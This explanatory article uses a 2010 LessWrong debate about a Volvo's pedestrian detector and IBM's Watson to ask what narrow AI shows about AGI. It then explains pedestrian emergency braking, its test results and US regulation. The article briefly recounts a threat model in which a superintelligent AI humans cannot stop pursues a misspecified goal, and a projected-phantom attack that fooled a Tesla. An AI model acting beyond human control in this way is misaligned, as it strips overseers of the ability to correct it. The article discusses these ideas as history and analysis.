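# Pedestrian detection, question answering and general intelligence: what narrow AI systems show about AGI

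## How a car's pedestrian detector became an argument about general AI

Narrow artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is software built or trained for one task or a few related tasks, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image, planning a driving route or answering quiz questions. It cannot take on unrelated tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system that can learn and do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, though definitions differ. Companies have sold narrow systems for decades, and people who disagree about AGI often cite those products as evidence about how close AGI is and whether anyone could make it safe.

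Around the end of 2010, members of LessWrong, a forum where AI is a major topic, had this kind of argument about a Volvo that braked for pedestrians. The argument was short and fairly bad-tempered, but it covered most of the important points. To follow it, readers need to know a few technical terms and something about the small charity the members were arguing over.

### Classifiers, training and general models

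A pedestrian detector depends on a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. In a car, the input might be a patch of a camera image, and the categories "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian". Nobody can write down a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers train the classifier on examples. They collect many images that people have labelled, run the program on them, and use a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce its errors. If the training works, the program also labels most new images correctly.

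A neural network is one kind of program that engineers can train this way. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, then adds up the results and passes a value on to the next layer.

A pretrained general model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then use or adapt for many particular tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from huge collections of text. Large language models did not exist when the LessWrong argument took place, so both sides were reasoning about general intelligence from systems that each did one thing.

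### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

The charity was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2016) described itself as a Berkeley nonprofit doing basic research on technical questions about smarter-than-human AI. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2001, he described the design features that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The term "Friendly AI" came to mean a very capable AI that reliably acts for the good of humans.

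One of the clearest summaries of the Institute's reasoning came from a critic, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why he would not recommend the Institute to donors. As he understood the Institute's argument, someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to bring about whatever scores highest. Humans will be unable to stop it. Because the things humans value are a tiny subset of what is possible, a utility function written without great care will almost certainly leave them out, with consequences as bad as extinction.

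Part of the urgency came from the idea of an intelligence explosion. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes a machine that surpasses people at designing AI, improves itself, gets better at improving itself, and soon far exceeds human intelligence. In his 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that the default result of such a process is an unfriendly AI built by researchers with shallow insights, and that the result to aim for is a Friendly AI built with deep insight. The Institute therefore put theory first, and it had no commercial product that outsiders could use to judge its competence.

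### The Volvo and its supplier

The argument began with *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*, in which a contributor who signed as multifoliaterose doubted that research on Friendly AI was a cost-effective way to reduce the risk of human extinction, because nobody had divided the problem into pieces small enough to work on. One example was getting a hypothetical AGI "to recognize humans as distinguished beings". Multifoliaterose could not see how anyone would start on this, and even after solving it, researchers would still have to make the AGI friendly towards humans.

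One commenter answered with an advertisement for the Volvo S60, writing that this existing machine seemed to identify humans and behave nicely towards them. The car's pedestrian detection was modest. According to Streetsblog's *Will “Crash-Proof” Cars Make Drivers More Dangerous?* (2009), published the year before the system went on sale, it looked for pedestrians within a 60-degree angle ahead of the car and flashed a red light on the windscreen if a collision was coming. If the driver failed to react, the car braked by itself, and below 25 km/h it could stop completely. The system could not yet recognise cyclists.

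This reply is better than it looks, because it answers somebody who could not see where to start. A program that picks out humans from everything else in a street scene is a start on recognising them. It does not address friendliness, which the post had stated as a separate problem.

Another commenter, XiXiDu, thought the Volvo was probably not what multifoliaterose had in mind, but used it to criticize the Institute. The car's pedestrian detector, which used a single camera, came from Mobileye, a company of 200 employees founded in 1999. XiXiDu would have been impressed if the Institute had managed anything nearly as sophisticated, and asked whether anyone had seen proof that Yudkowsky had the mathematical or programming skill to produce such a detector, let alone friendliness. XiXiDu later added the example of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, which ran more than 100 algorithms on each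 question, and asked whether a few people could get to AGI by thinking hard if it took a company like IBM to build Watson.

The challenge was partly about credentials, and donors can fairly ask what a research group is able to build. But it also assumed that pedestrian detection and Friendly AI lie on one scale of difficulty, so that a group unable to do the easier thing has no hope of doing the harder one. The replies mostly attacked that assumption.

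### Insight, implementation and moral standing

Several commenters held that creating AGI had little to do with programming skill. One argued that a key insight into the nature of thought might produce AGI, but a clever sorting algorithm would not. Another wrote that AGI needed Judea Pearl, a theorist of probabilistic and causal reasoning, more than John Carmack, a celebrated video game programmer. On this view, programmers could be hired, and coding a finished theory would be far easier than finding it. One defender of the Institute imagined extremely intelligent people having their few insights only after studying several related fields full time for fifteen years.

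If that is right, the size of Mobileye's staff is no guide to what AGI requires. Some people working towards AGI had much smaller teams in mind. Ben Goertzel, for example, estimated in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly* (2010) that reasonably fast progress needed a minimal core of about ten of the right people working full time on AI development. But he wanted mostly great AI programmers who also understood theory, so his view on skill was closer to XiXiDu's. His figure was also for a planned project, with no finished AGI to support it, whereas Mobileye's 200 people had a detector in a production car.

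Yudkowsky had a more general reason to distrust headcounts. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* quotes his view that science scales "ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists" and that an extra decade is worth much more than extra staff. If he is right, we learn little from the 200 employees and more from the eleven years between Mobileye's founding and the S60. Mobileye spent those years on one function, and a good deal was still missing from it.

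XiXiDu did not accept that theory could come first and code afterwards, and thought progress would probably take hard science: studies of the brain, large experiments on supercomputers, special hardware, and plenty of coding and debugging. Another participant argued more cautiously that researchers might need to program and test their ideas continually to find out which theory was correct, in which case they could not finish the theory and then hire people to implement it. A commenter on *Friendly AI Research and Taskification* said that existing decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, was already good enough to automate 99% of jobs, if only anyone knew how to implement it. The percentage is rhetorical, but a sound theory can go unused because no one knows how to put it into practice.

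Karnofsky made a related objection about safety, arguing that complex plans usually fail when their makers get no feedback along the way. He quoted a comparison with cryptography by another LessWrong member, Wei Dai. Cryptographers publish proofs that a scheme is secure, but sometimes the proof is wrong or the formal definition of security leaves something out. This still happens after decades of practice, and the first proof that an AGI is Friendly would be written without that practice.

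Neither side could settle the matter, and one commenter said that nobody really knew. The much later *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* still leaves open whether AGI will arrive through "aha" moments or a long slow grind. It also raises the practical worry that during a slow grind, without a visible breakthrough, builders may not know whether they have overcome the difficulty at all.

Another reply was about the Volvo rather than staff and skill. Its author wrote, with heavy irony, that there might be "some slight difference" between two problems. One is to observe a large part of the physical world by various means, recognise without error that certain processes in it are agents with moral standing, and make open-ended plans to give them the ethically best kind of existence. The other is to analyse video for patterns that roughly match the flat projection of an average human shape,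 and change course to avoid a collision.

A later experiment shows that the visual pattern a car's software responds to can appear without the person its makers care about. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* reports that researchers made a Tesla brake by projecting the image of a pedestrian onto a road. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often cars err in ordinary traffic.

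Participants also disputed the category "human". One expected genetic engineering and artificial augmentation to make humans harder to recognise. Another doubted that an AGI should single out humans rather than consider sentient beings in general. A car maker doesn't need to answer these questions, because detecting a human outline works well enough for deciding when to brake.

The Institute's side offered little in answer to the original complaint. A participant in its visiting fellows programme, speaking unofficially in the comments on the post, said the fellows had lists of hundreds of subproblems but did not know which ones needed solving or whether they had phrased them correctly. Nearly three years later, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky still said that one of his next actions was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI.

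### Four inferences from narrow systems

The participants drew several conclusions from the same few machines, often without separating them. Four are worth testing one at a time, because each depends on its own premise and a reader can accept one while rejecting the rest.

The most hopeful argument is that cars now find pedestrians and programs answer quiz questions, so the field must be part of the way to AGI. One commenter on multifoliaterose's post regarded "AGI" as the marketing term of a breakaway group and thought mainstream machine learning highly relevant to the goal. The same commenter picked 2025 as the most likely year for AGI to arrive, which, counting from the 1950s, put the field about 80% of the way there in time. A sceptic in the Volvo discussion saw nothing conceptually revolutionary in Watson and no strong link between programs like it and AGI. The two disagreed over whether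 narrow AI leads to AGI, and listing successes cannot settle that. GiveWell (2011) recorded a similar disagreement in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute. Asked whether the huge volume of ordinary AI research might make the Institute's work irrelevant, Tallinn said he would look instead to neuroscientists and AGI startups, with Google as a possible exception among companies.

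XiXiDu's figures support the opposite inference, that if one function in one car took 200 people eleven years, a machine able to do everything people do must be very far away. This follows only if developers have to build general ability one task at a time. If a single method produced many abilities at once, the effort spent on the first narrow system would be a poor guide to the effort needed for a general one. Another commenter offered the atomic bomb as a warning against such estimates: in 1939 nobody knew how to make one, and six years later atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Multifoliaterose replied by asking whether nuclear physics in 1939 was really so primitive that it offered no research programme.

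The remark about the Volvo behaving nicely rests on the assumption that once a machine can detect people, getting it to treat them well is a small further step. Braking makes this look plausible because what is good for a pedestrian in front of a moving car is almost the same as not being hit. The two may differ more when a machine can affect a person in more than one way.

The final argument is that because making a car brake dependably for pedestrians takes a great deal of work, making a general system safe should take enormously more. This assumes that both kinds of safety require the same sort of work in different amounts. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) at least divides the subject differently, with one section on the near future of AI and another on keeping AI safe as it approaches humans in intelligence.

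Karnofsky drew a more comforting lesson from narrow software. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. He called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would carry out the highest-scoring action itself. He argued that people should expect AGI to be able to run as a tool by default, since practically all existing software could, and that an AGI that only reported its conclusions would be far safer than one that acted on them. He was much less hopeful about the Institute's plan. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched on an AGI that it sincerely believed to be Friendly, even after a hundred experts had checked the argument.

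## How a car detects a pedestrian, and how reliably

The Volvo S60 in the LessWrong argument used a radar unit in the grille, a camera in front of the interior mirror and a central control unit, according to Volvo Cars. The radar detected an object and measured its distance, and the camera determined what type of object it was. Volvo called the feature a world first at its launch, and said the car could brake in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian at speeds up to 35 km/h.

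Engineers now call this function pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB). The software must find places in an image where a person might be, classify each one, track each detected person from one image to the next, estimate the distance and time to collision, and brake early enough to prevent the collision or make it less severe. A mistake at any step can lead to a collision or needless hard braking.

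### Finding a person in an image

A car's camera takes perhaps 30 images, or frames, a second. Each frame is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour, and a pedestrian 30 metres away fills only a small part of it. Older detectors slid a rectangular window across the frame and classified its contents at every position. They then repeated the search with windows of other sizes, because a nearby person looks bigger than a distant one. Software can skip windows in the sky, because pedestrians usually stand on the ground, and it can use a radar echo to narrow the search to one part of the frame. Volvo Cars' *Pedestrian and Cyclist Detection with full auto brake* (2013) describes a system in which the radar scanned the area ahead and the camera then confirmed whether an object was a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian.

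Searching like this requires a classifier that makes very few errors. A classifier that examines 50,000 windows in each frame and wrongly reports a person in only one window out of a million still produces a false alarm every 20 frames, or more than one a second.

For years, other researchers tried to beat the method in Dalal and Triggs's *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). It uses the edges in an image, because the shape of a person varies less than the colour of their clothes. Ramalingam's lecture slides, *Human detection using histogram of oriented gradients*, describe the steps. The software first compresses the range of brightness values. At each pixel it then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which brightness changes fastest and how sharply it changes. It divides the window into small cells and makes a tally, or histogram, of how much edge each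 cell has in each direction, with sharper edges counting for more. Finally, it rescales the tallies against those of neighbouring cells, so that a person in shade and a person in sunlight produce similar numbers, and joins them into one long list.

In the usual set-up the window is 64 pixels wide and 128 high, each cell is 8 pixels square, and there are nine directions. The rescaling works on overlapping blocks of four cells. A window holds 7 × 15 = 105 such blocks, so the list has 105 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number x by its own weight w and adds everything up with a constant b:

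score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₇₈₀x₃₇₈₀ + b

If the score is above a threshold, the program reports a person. Training finds the weights that separate the labelled people from the labelled background by as wide a margin as possible, and a classifier trained this way is called a linear support vector machine. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (people the detector fails to report) but increases false alarms (reports of people who are not there).

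Dalal and Triggs found that the method needed fine detail about the direction of edges but only fairly coarse detail about their position, plausibly because people hold their arms and legs in slightly different places while the overall arrangement of edges stays much the same. On an existing collection of pedestrian images from MIT, the method separated people from background almost perfectly. This was mostly because the test was too easy, so they assembled a harder collection, with more than 1,800 annotated images of people in varied poses and against varied backgrounds.

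During the 2010s, neural networks replaced this design. Dalal and Triggs had chosen by hand what the classifier would measure. In a convolutional neural network, the early layers pass small filters over the image, and training sets the filter values along with all the other weights. After training, early filters often respond to edges, and later layers to combinations of edges, such as a head above shoulders. Networks also took over the search for candidate regions. Some designs propose regions and then classify them, and others predict boxes and categories for the whole frame in one pass. Neural networks made far fewer errors than the older detectors, but no engineer can read their millions of weights as a description of a person.

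Current cars use later neural networks than those early detectors. Often a single network finds pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings, with shared early layers and separate outputs. Manufacturers publish few details. The sensors also differ from car to car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tested eight small SUVs for *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). Some used one camera, some two, some a camera with radar, and one used radar alone.

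### Tracking and false alarms

A detection in a single frame is a poor reason to brake, so the software matches it with detections in later frames. The detection becomes more credible if the person keeps appearing where their earlier movement predicts, and the software can discard it if it disappears after one frame. A film from the S60's camera, published by Volvo Cars, shows this tracking, with a pink box for each pedestrian, an identification number above the box and a distance in metres below it.

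For example, if a person drives 400 hours a year, a camera running at 30 frames a second captures 400 × 3,600 × 30 = 43.2 million frames. With one false alarm per million frames, the detector would produce about 43 false alarms a year. If the car braked hard each time, it would do so for no reason almost every week, and few people would keep it.

Suppose the software brakes only after three detections in a row. This prevents some false alarms, but far fewer than it would if the errors were independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. A road sign that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like a person a thirtieth of a second later. If each false detection has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame, the requirement cuts the 43 false alarms to about 11. If the errors were independent, the chance of three false detections in a row at a given point would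 be one in a billion billion, and a billion such cars would have fewer than one false alarm a year between them. The pedestrian that researchers projected onto a road to fool a Tesla would pass this kind of check easily, since the projection is there in every frame.

The car also keeps moving while it waits for more frames. At 45 mph it travels about 0.7 metres per frame, or nearly 7 metres in ten frames. A second type of sensor can help more than extra frames from the same camera, because its errors have different causes. A shadow may look like an obstacle in a camera image, but it doesn't reflect radar.

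Truckers have described emergency braking falsely triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve, according to *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. In 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. These cases show why engineers cannot simply lower the detection threshold until the system never misses anyone, although they do not involve pedestrian detection.

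Misses persist from frame to frame. If a detector misses someone in dark clothes on an unlit road, it may keep missing them until the car is too close to stop.

### Distance, time to collision and the decision to brake

A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. With a single camera, software can estimate distance from the point where a person's feet meet the road, because on flat ground a nearer object appears lower in the image:

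distance = camera height × focal length ÷ feet's depth below the horizon

The last two quantities are in pixels. If the camera sits 1.2 metres above the road, its focal length is 1,000 pixels and the feet appear 40 pixels below the horizon, the person is 30 metres away. An error of one pixel changes this estimate by about 0.8 metres, or by about 3 metres if the person is 60 metres away. Hills and the dip of the car's nose when it brakes cause further errors.

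Software can also infer distance from a person's apparent height, but it has to assume the person's real height. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away looks about as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 28 metres away. With two cameras mounted side by side, the software can work out distance without this assumption by comparing where the person appears in each image. Radar measures distance directly from the time an echo takes to return, and the S60 used radar to measure distance.

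Time to collision is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 15 metres a second will reach them in two seconds. A single camera is enough to estimate this time, even when the distance is unknown, because the image of an approaching object grows. If a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall in the image and growing by 50 pixels a second, the time to collision is about two seconds. The person's real height cancels out, so the calculation works equally well for a child.

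The software must also predict whether the pedestrian will be in the car's path at that moment, and whether the brakes can still prevent a collision. To stop within distance d from speed v, a car needs a deceleration of v² ÷ 2d. Engineers divide this by the maximum deceleration the brakes can deliver and call the result the brake threat number. If it is above 1, the car can't stop in time and will hit the pedestrian unless somebody steers or the pedestrian moves.

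The distance a car needs to stop rises steeply with speed. This example assumes that half a second passes between detection and full braking, and that the car then slows at 0.9 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. From 25 mph, the car travels 5.6 metres during the delay and 7.1 metres while braking, or about 13 metres in total. From 45 mph, it travels 10 and 23 metres, or about 33 metres in total. Mobileye, the supplier of the S60's detector, once quoted a range of 30 metres for detecting pedestrians. That is more than enough at 25 mph, but a car going 45 mph that first detected a pedestrian at 30 metres would still be travelling at about 16 mph when it reached them.

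A longer range would help, but the software would still have to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road. A car travelling at 45 mph covers the 33 metres in about 1.6 seconds, and in that time someone walking at an ordinary pace covers a little over 2 metres. To stop in time, the software may have to start braking while the person is still on the pavement. Most people who walk up to a kerb stop there, so braking for all of them will cause a great deal of false braking, but if the software waits until somebody steps out, it will sometimes brake too late.

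Volvo Cars told owners in *Collision warning*, a page on the system's limitations, that the sensors have a limited range for pedestrians and cyclists and work best for them at speeds up to 50 km/h.

### What crash records and track tests show

The broadest evidence from real roads is the 2022 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino, which examined nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from many manufacturers, all from the 2017 to 2020 model years. She compared pedestrian crash rates for identical vehicles with and without PAEB, controlling for headlight quality and the driver's age, gender and other characteristics. Cars with PAEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes per vehicle, and 30% fewer crashes that caused injury.

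The comparison is good because it holds the car's design constant. People who choose a car with PAEB may also be more careful drivers, although the adjustments for driver characteristics should remove part of that difference. Even if PAEB accounts for the full 27% reduction, almost three-quarters of the crashes remain. The result supports fitting the technology to cars, but it does not show that a car will reliably stop for a person.

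For about 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also had details of the lighting, the speed limit and the car's movement. PAEB reduced the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial lighting. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Some of these groups must have been small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the result for unlit roads is worrying, because three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

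Track tests also suggest that these systems work less well in the dark. When IIHS ran its standard daytime test on the eight small SUVs in full darkness, performance generally fell enough to lower a car's rating from "superior", the highest, to "advanced", the middle rating, with high beams, and to "basic", the lowest, with low beams. The exception was the Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar and did as well in the dark as in daylight, though it had been the worst performer in daylight. The two best performers at night combined a camera with radar, but three other cars with the same combination did no better than the two without radar, so adding radar did not guarantee better performance.

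Kidd, Riexinger, Perez-Rapela and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed a much larger set of 5,894 IIHS trials, covering 212 vehicles from the 2018 to 2023 model years. From the brake threat numbers, they calculated that an average system could avoid the dummy at speeds up to 67 km/h (about 42 mph) by day, or at night with high beams, but only up to 49 km/h (about 30 mph) at night with low beams. With low beams, the systems also braked later as speed increased. High beams made night performance resemble daytime performance, which suggests that much of the problem is a lack of light.

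Newer cars seem to be better at avoiding pedestrians at night. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) found that the cars it tested avoided none of the night-time collisions. AAA repeated the procedure for its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) with a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy that crossed its path at a right angle. At night, the cars avoided the dummy 60% of the time.

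Going from 0% to 60% in six years is real progress, but the test covered only four cars and was fairly easy, with flat, dry asphalt and a dummy that crossed in the open. A car needs about 13 metres to stop from 25 mph, and ordinary headlights reach much farther, so the remaining failures are more likely to come from slow or failed recognition than from a lack of range.

### Reflective clothing and unfamiliar conditions

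Road workers wear reflective clothing so that drivers will notice them. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of how a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester responded to such clothing. Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the track. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at the federally recommended 20 lux.

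The Subaru avoided the dummy in every trial but one, when it slowed by more than 80%. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its trials and the Mazda in 88%. Their average speed reductions on low beams were as follows.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda, no lighting | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no lighting | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
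| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips, under any lighting. A lack of light cannot explain this, because under the brightest lighting the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in plain black clothes but did not slow when strips were added to them. The Honda also did worse with white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. David Kidd, the study's author, said that moving strips on the limbs help human drivers recognise a person quickly. He thought the strips had probably confounded the sensors, but IIHS did not know why the two systems performed poorly.

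AAA also tested high-visibility clothing. By day it did no harm, and the cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time. At night the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Together with the Subaru's results, this means that reflective clothing defeats some PAEB systems but not others, and a buyer would have trouble telling which. The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in the institute's earlier night-time ratings, but the dummies in that test wore black shirts and blue trousers.

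A likely explanation is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. A classifier's accuracy on images like its training examples does not reliably predict its accuracy on unusual ones. If few people in the training images wore reflective strips at night, training would have done little to correct a network's failure to detect them. The manufacturers have not published their training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis for the Honda and the Mazda.

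*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection: The Elephant in the Room* (Hasan, Liao, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that leading pedestrian detectors did well on the dataset they were trained on but much worse on others. A general object detector had no features designed especially for pedestrians, yet its performance held up much better on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers blamed designs tuned to popular benchmarks, and training images with too few people and too little variety. Training first on varied images from the web helped. So even within this narrow task, broader training and a less specialised design made a detector more dependable on unfamiliar streets.

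Detectors can also be less reliable for some groups of people. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran eight neural-network detectors on street images they had labelled for people's apparent age, gender and skin tone. The proportion of children the detectors missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults. Children are smaller, so they occupy fewer pixels. These were research detectors running on single images, so the figure does not apply to production cars that use tracking and radar. Track tests provide limited evidence about children. The standard IIHS test includes a child dummy, but the AAA tests, the clothing study and the analysis by Kidd and colleagues all used adult-sized ones.

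### The American braking rule and its proposed delay

Nearly all new American cars have some form of automatic emergency braking, largely because of a voluntary agreement that 20 manufacturers made in 2016. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), they have now met its last target. A car could qualify by slowing by as little as 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph with another vehicle as the target. The agreement did not require pedestrian detection, though most current systems have it.

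In 2021 Congress told the government to set minimum standards, and in May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which covers automatic braking in new cars and light trucks. Automatic braking for pedestrians must operate at speeds between about 6 and 45 mph (NHTSA, 2024). In track tests, by day and in darkness, the car must not touch the pedestrian dummy. Tests of braking behind other vehicles go up to 62 mph. The standard also includes two tests for false activation and requires the car to warn the driver if the system detects a malfunction. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply.

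The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, objected that the ban on contact was impracticable. It pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 research avoided the vehicle ahead at every test speed and in every scenario, and that even this car did not do so on every run of the hardest test. The Alliance also pointed out that, across three vehicles tested at speeds up to 40 km/h, the moment the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 1.7 metres in that time. Carmakers asked NHTSA to permit contact at speeds up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven.

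NHTSA refused both requests. It accepted that the standard would force carmakers to develop better technology, but said the law allowed this. The car that came closest to passing cost less than the market average, and its makers had not designed it to meet the new standard. NHTSA also pointed to rapid improvement in an IIHS test of braking for a stationary car at 70 km/h, in which 10% of 2023 model-year vehicles avoided contact on every run and 56% did so a year later. Because the test used a car as the target, these results are weaker evidence that carmakers could meet the pedestrian requirements.

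In January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* criticised the lawsuit and argued for a minimum standard on the grounds that performance varied widely between models and many systems did not protect pedestrians effectively at night. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the new Trump administration began reviewing the standard, the court put the case on hold in February 2025, and in March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing to propose extending the compliance deadline by two years. Pedestrian braking was also due to enter the government's consumer safety ratings with the 2026 model year, but NHTSA (2025) postponed the change by a year.

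On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The deadline for major manufacturers would move from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The notice of proposed rulemaking is open for public comment for 60 days, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the decision is final. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency reported that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light.

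The announcement gives no pass rates, so it doesn't show how far short the cars fell. It is consistent with the improvement AAA measured, because a car can do much better than its predecessors at 25 mph and still fail a stricter test at a higher speed. The stated concern in the notice, as Land Line quotes it, is that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore unable to sell them.

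John Bozzella, the head of the Alliance, welcomed the proposal but wanted changes to the standard as well as more time. He said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and manufacturers might withdraw some models, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The Alliance's main example was the requirement to avoid vehicles ahead at up to 62 mph, which does not involve recognising pedestrians.

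Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers with consumer, medical and safety organisations, argued that the original 2029 deadline gave carmakers more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars already had some form of automatic braking. The 90% figure is weaker support than it looks, because it can include systems that fall far short of the federal standard. The group also found it strange that the government was delaying this requirement while speeding up the deployment of driverless vehicles, which also use automatic braking. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million.

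Both sides accept that current systems perform unevenly, but they disagree about whether a firm deadline would improve the systems or push carmakers into selling cars that brake when they should not. NHTSA has asked for data on that risk, including how often cars brake for no reason and how dangerous unexpected braking is. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency adopts the proposal.

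## Question answering, from Watson's many algorithms to a single trained model

A pedestrian detector only has to sort images into two categories, while a quiz-show program has to find one right answer among millions of names, dates and phrases. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! using more than 100 techniques, many of them written for one narrow purpose. By 2020 a single neural network trained on text could answer most ordinary trivia questions without any of Watson's specialised parts.

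That change is relevant to a recurring dispute in the LessWrong argument about the Volvo over whether general intelligence will come from a few deep insights or from many separately engineered parts.

### Following one clue through Watson

On Jeopardy!, the host reads out a clue and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer earns the value of the clue and a wrong one costs the same amount, so a good player has to know when to stay silent. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how Watson found answers and decided whether to give them. One example is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Richard Nixon.

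Watson had no internet connection during play. Its engineers had loaded it beforehand with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and a program had added related passages from the web.

The software began by analysing the clue. Several parsers worked out its grammar, and other programs looked for the focus, which is the part that the answer would replace. In the Nixon clue, the focus is "He". The programs also looked for a word giving the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a chess clue whose answer is castling. The Nixon clue has no such word, so the software had to infer from the context that the answer was a person. About 12% of clues lack a type word. In a sample of 20,000 clues, IBM found 2,500 different answer types, and the 200 most common covered less than half the clues, so writing special code for each type would have been impractical.

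Watson then generated candidate answers by running several kinds of search over its stored text and databases and pulling out titles and names that might fit. This produced several hundred candidates, most of them wrong. The engineers accepted the wrong candidates because a later stage could discard them, but it could not recover a right answer that the search had missed. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for 85% of questions.

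Quick tests then cut the list to about 100 candidates. For each one, Watson searched again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 programs scored the results. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counted shared words and another that looked for matching sequences, such as the date, each gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, since both names are in the passage. A third scorer compared the grammar of the passage and the clue. It scored Nixon higher because he is the person pardoned in the passage, and the answer to the clue had to be the person pardoned.

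Other clues depended on other scorers. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a program that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about which country shares Chile's longest land border, a simple search favoured Bolivia because news reports often mentioned a border dispute, but geographical evidence and more reliable sources put Argentina ahead.

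Watson then had to turn all these scores into one confidence for each candidate. It first merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A model trained on old clues with known answers had learned how much weight each score deserved. A much simplified version, with three scores s and their weights w, would be:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + b))

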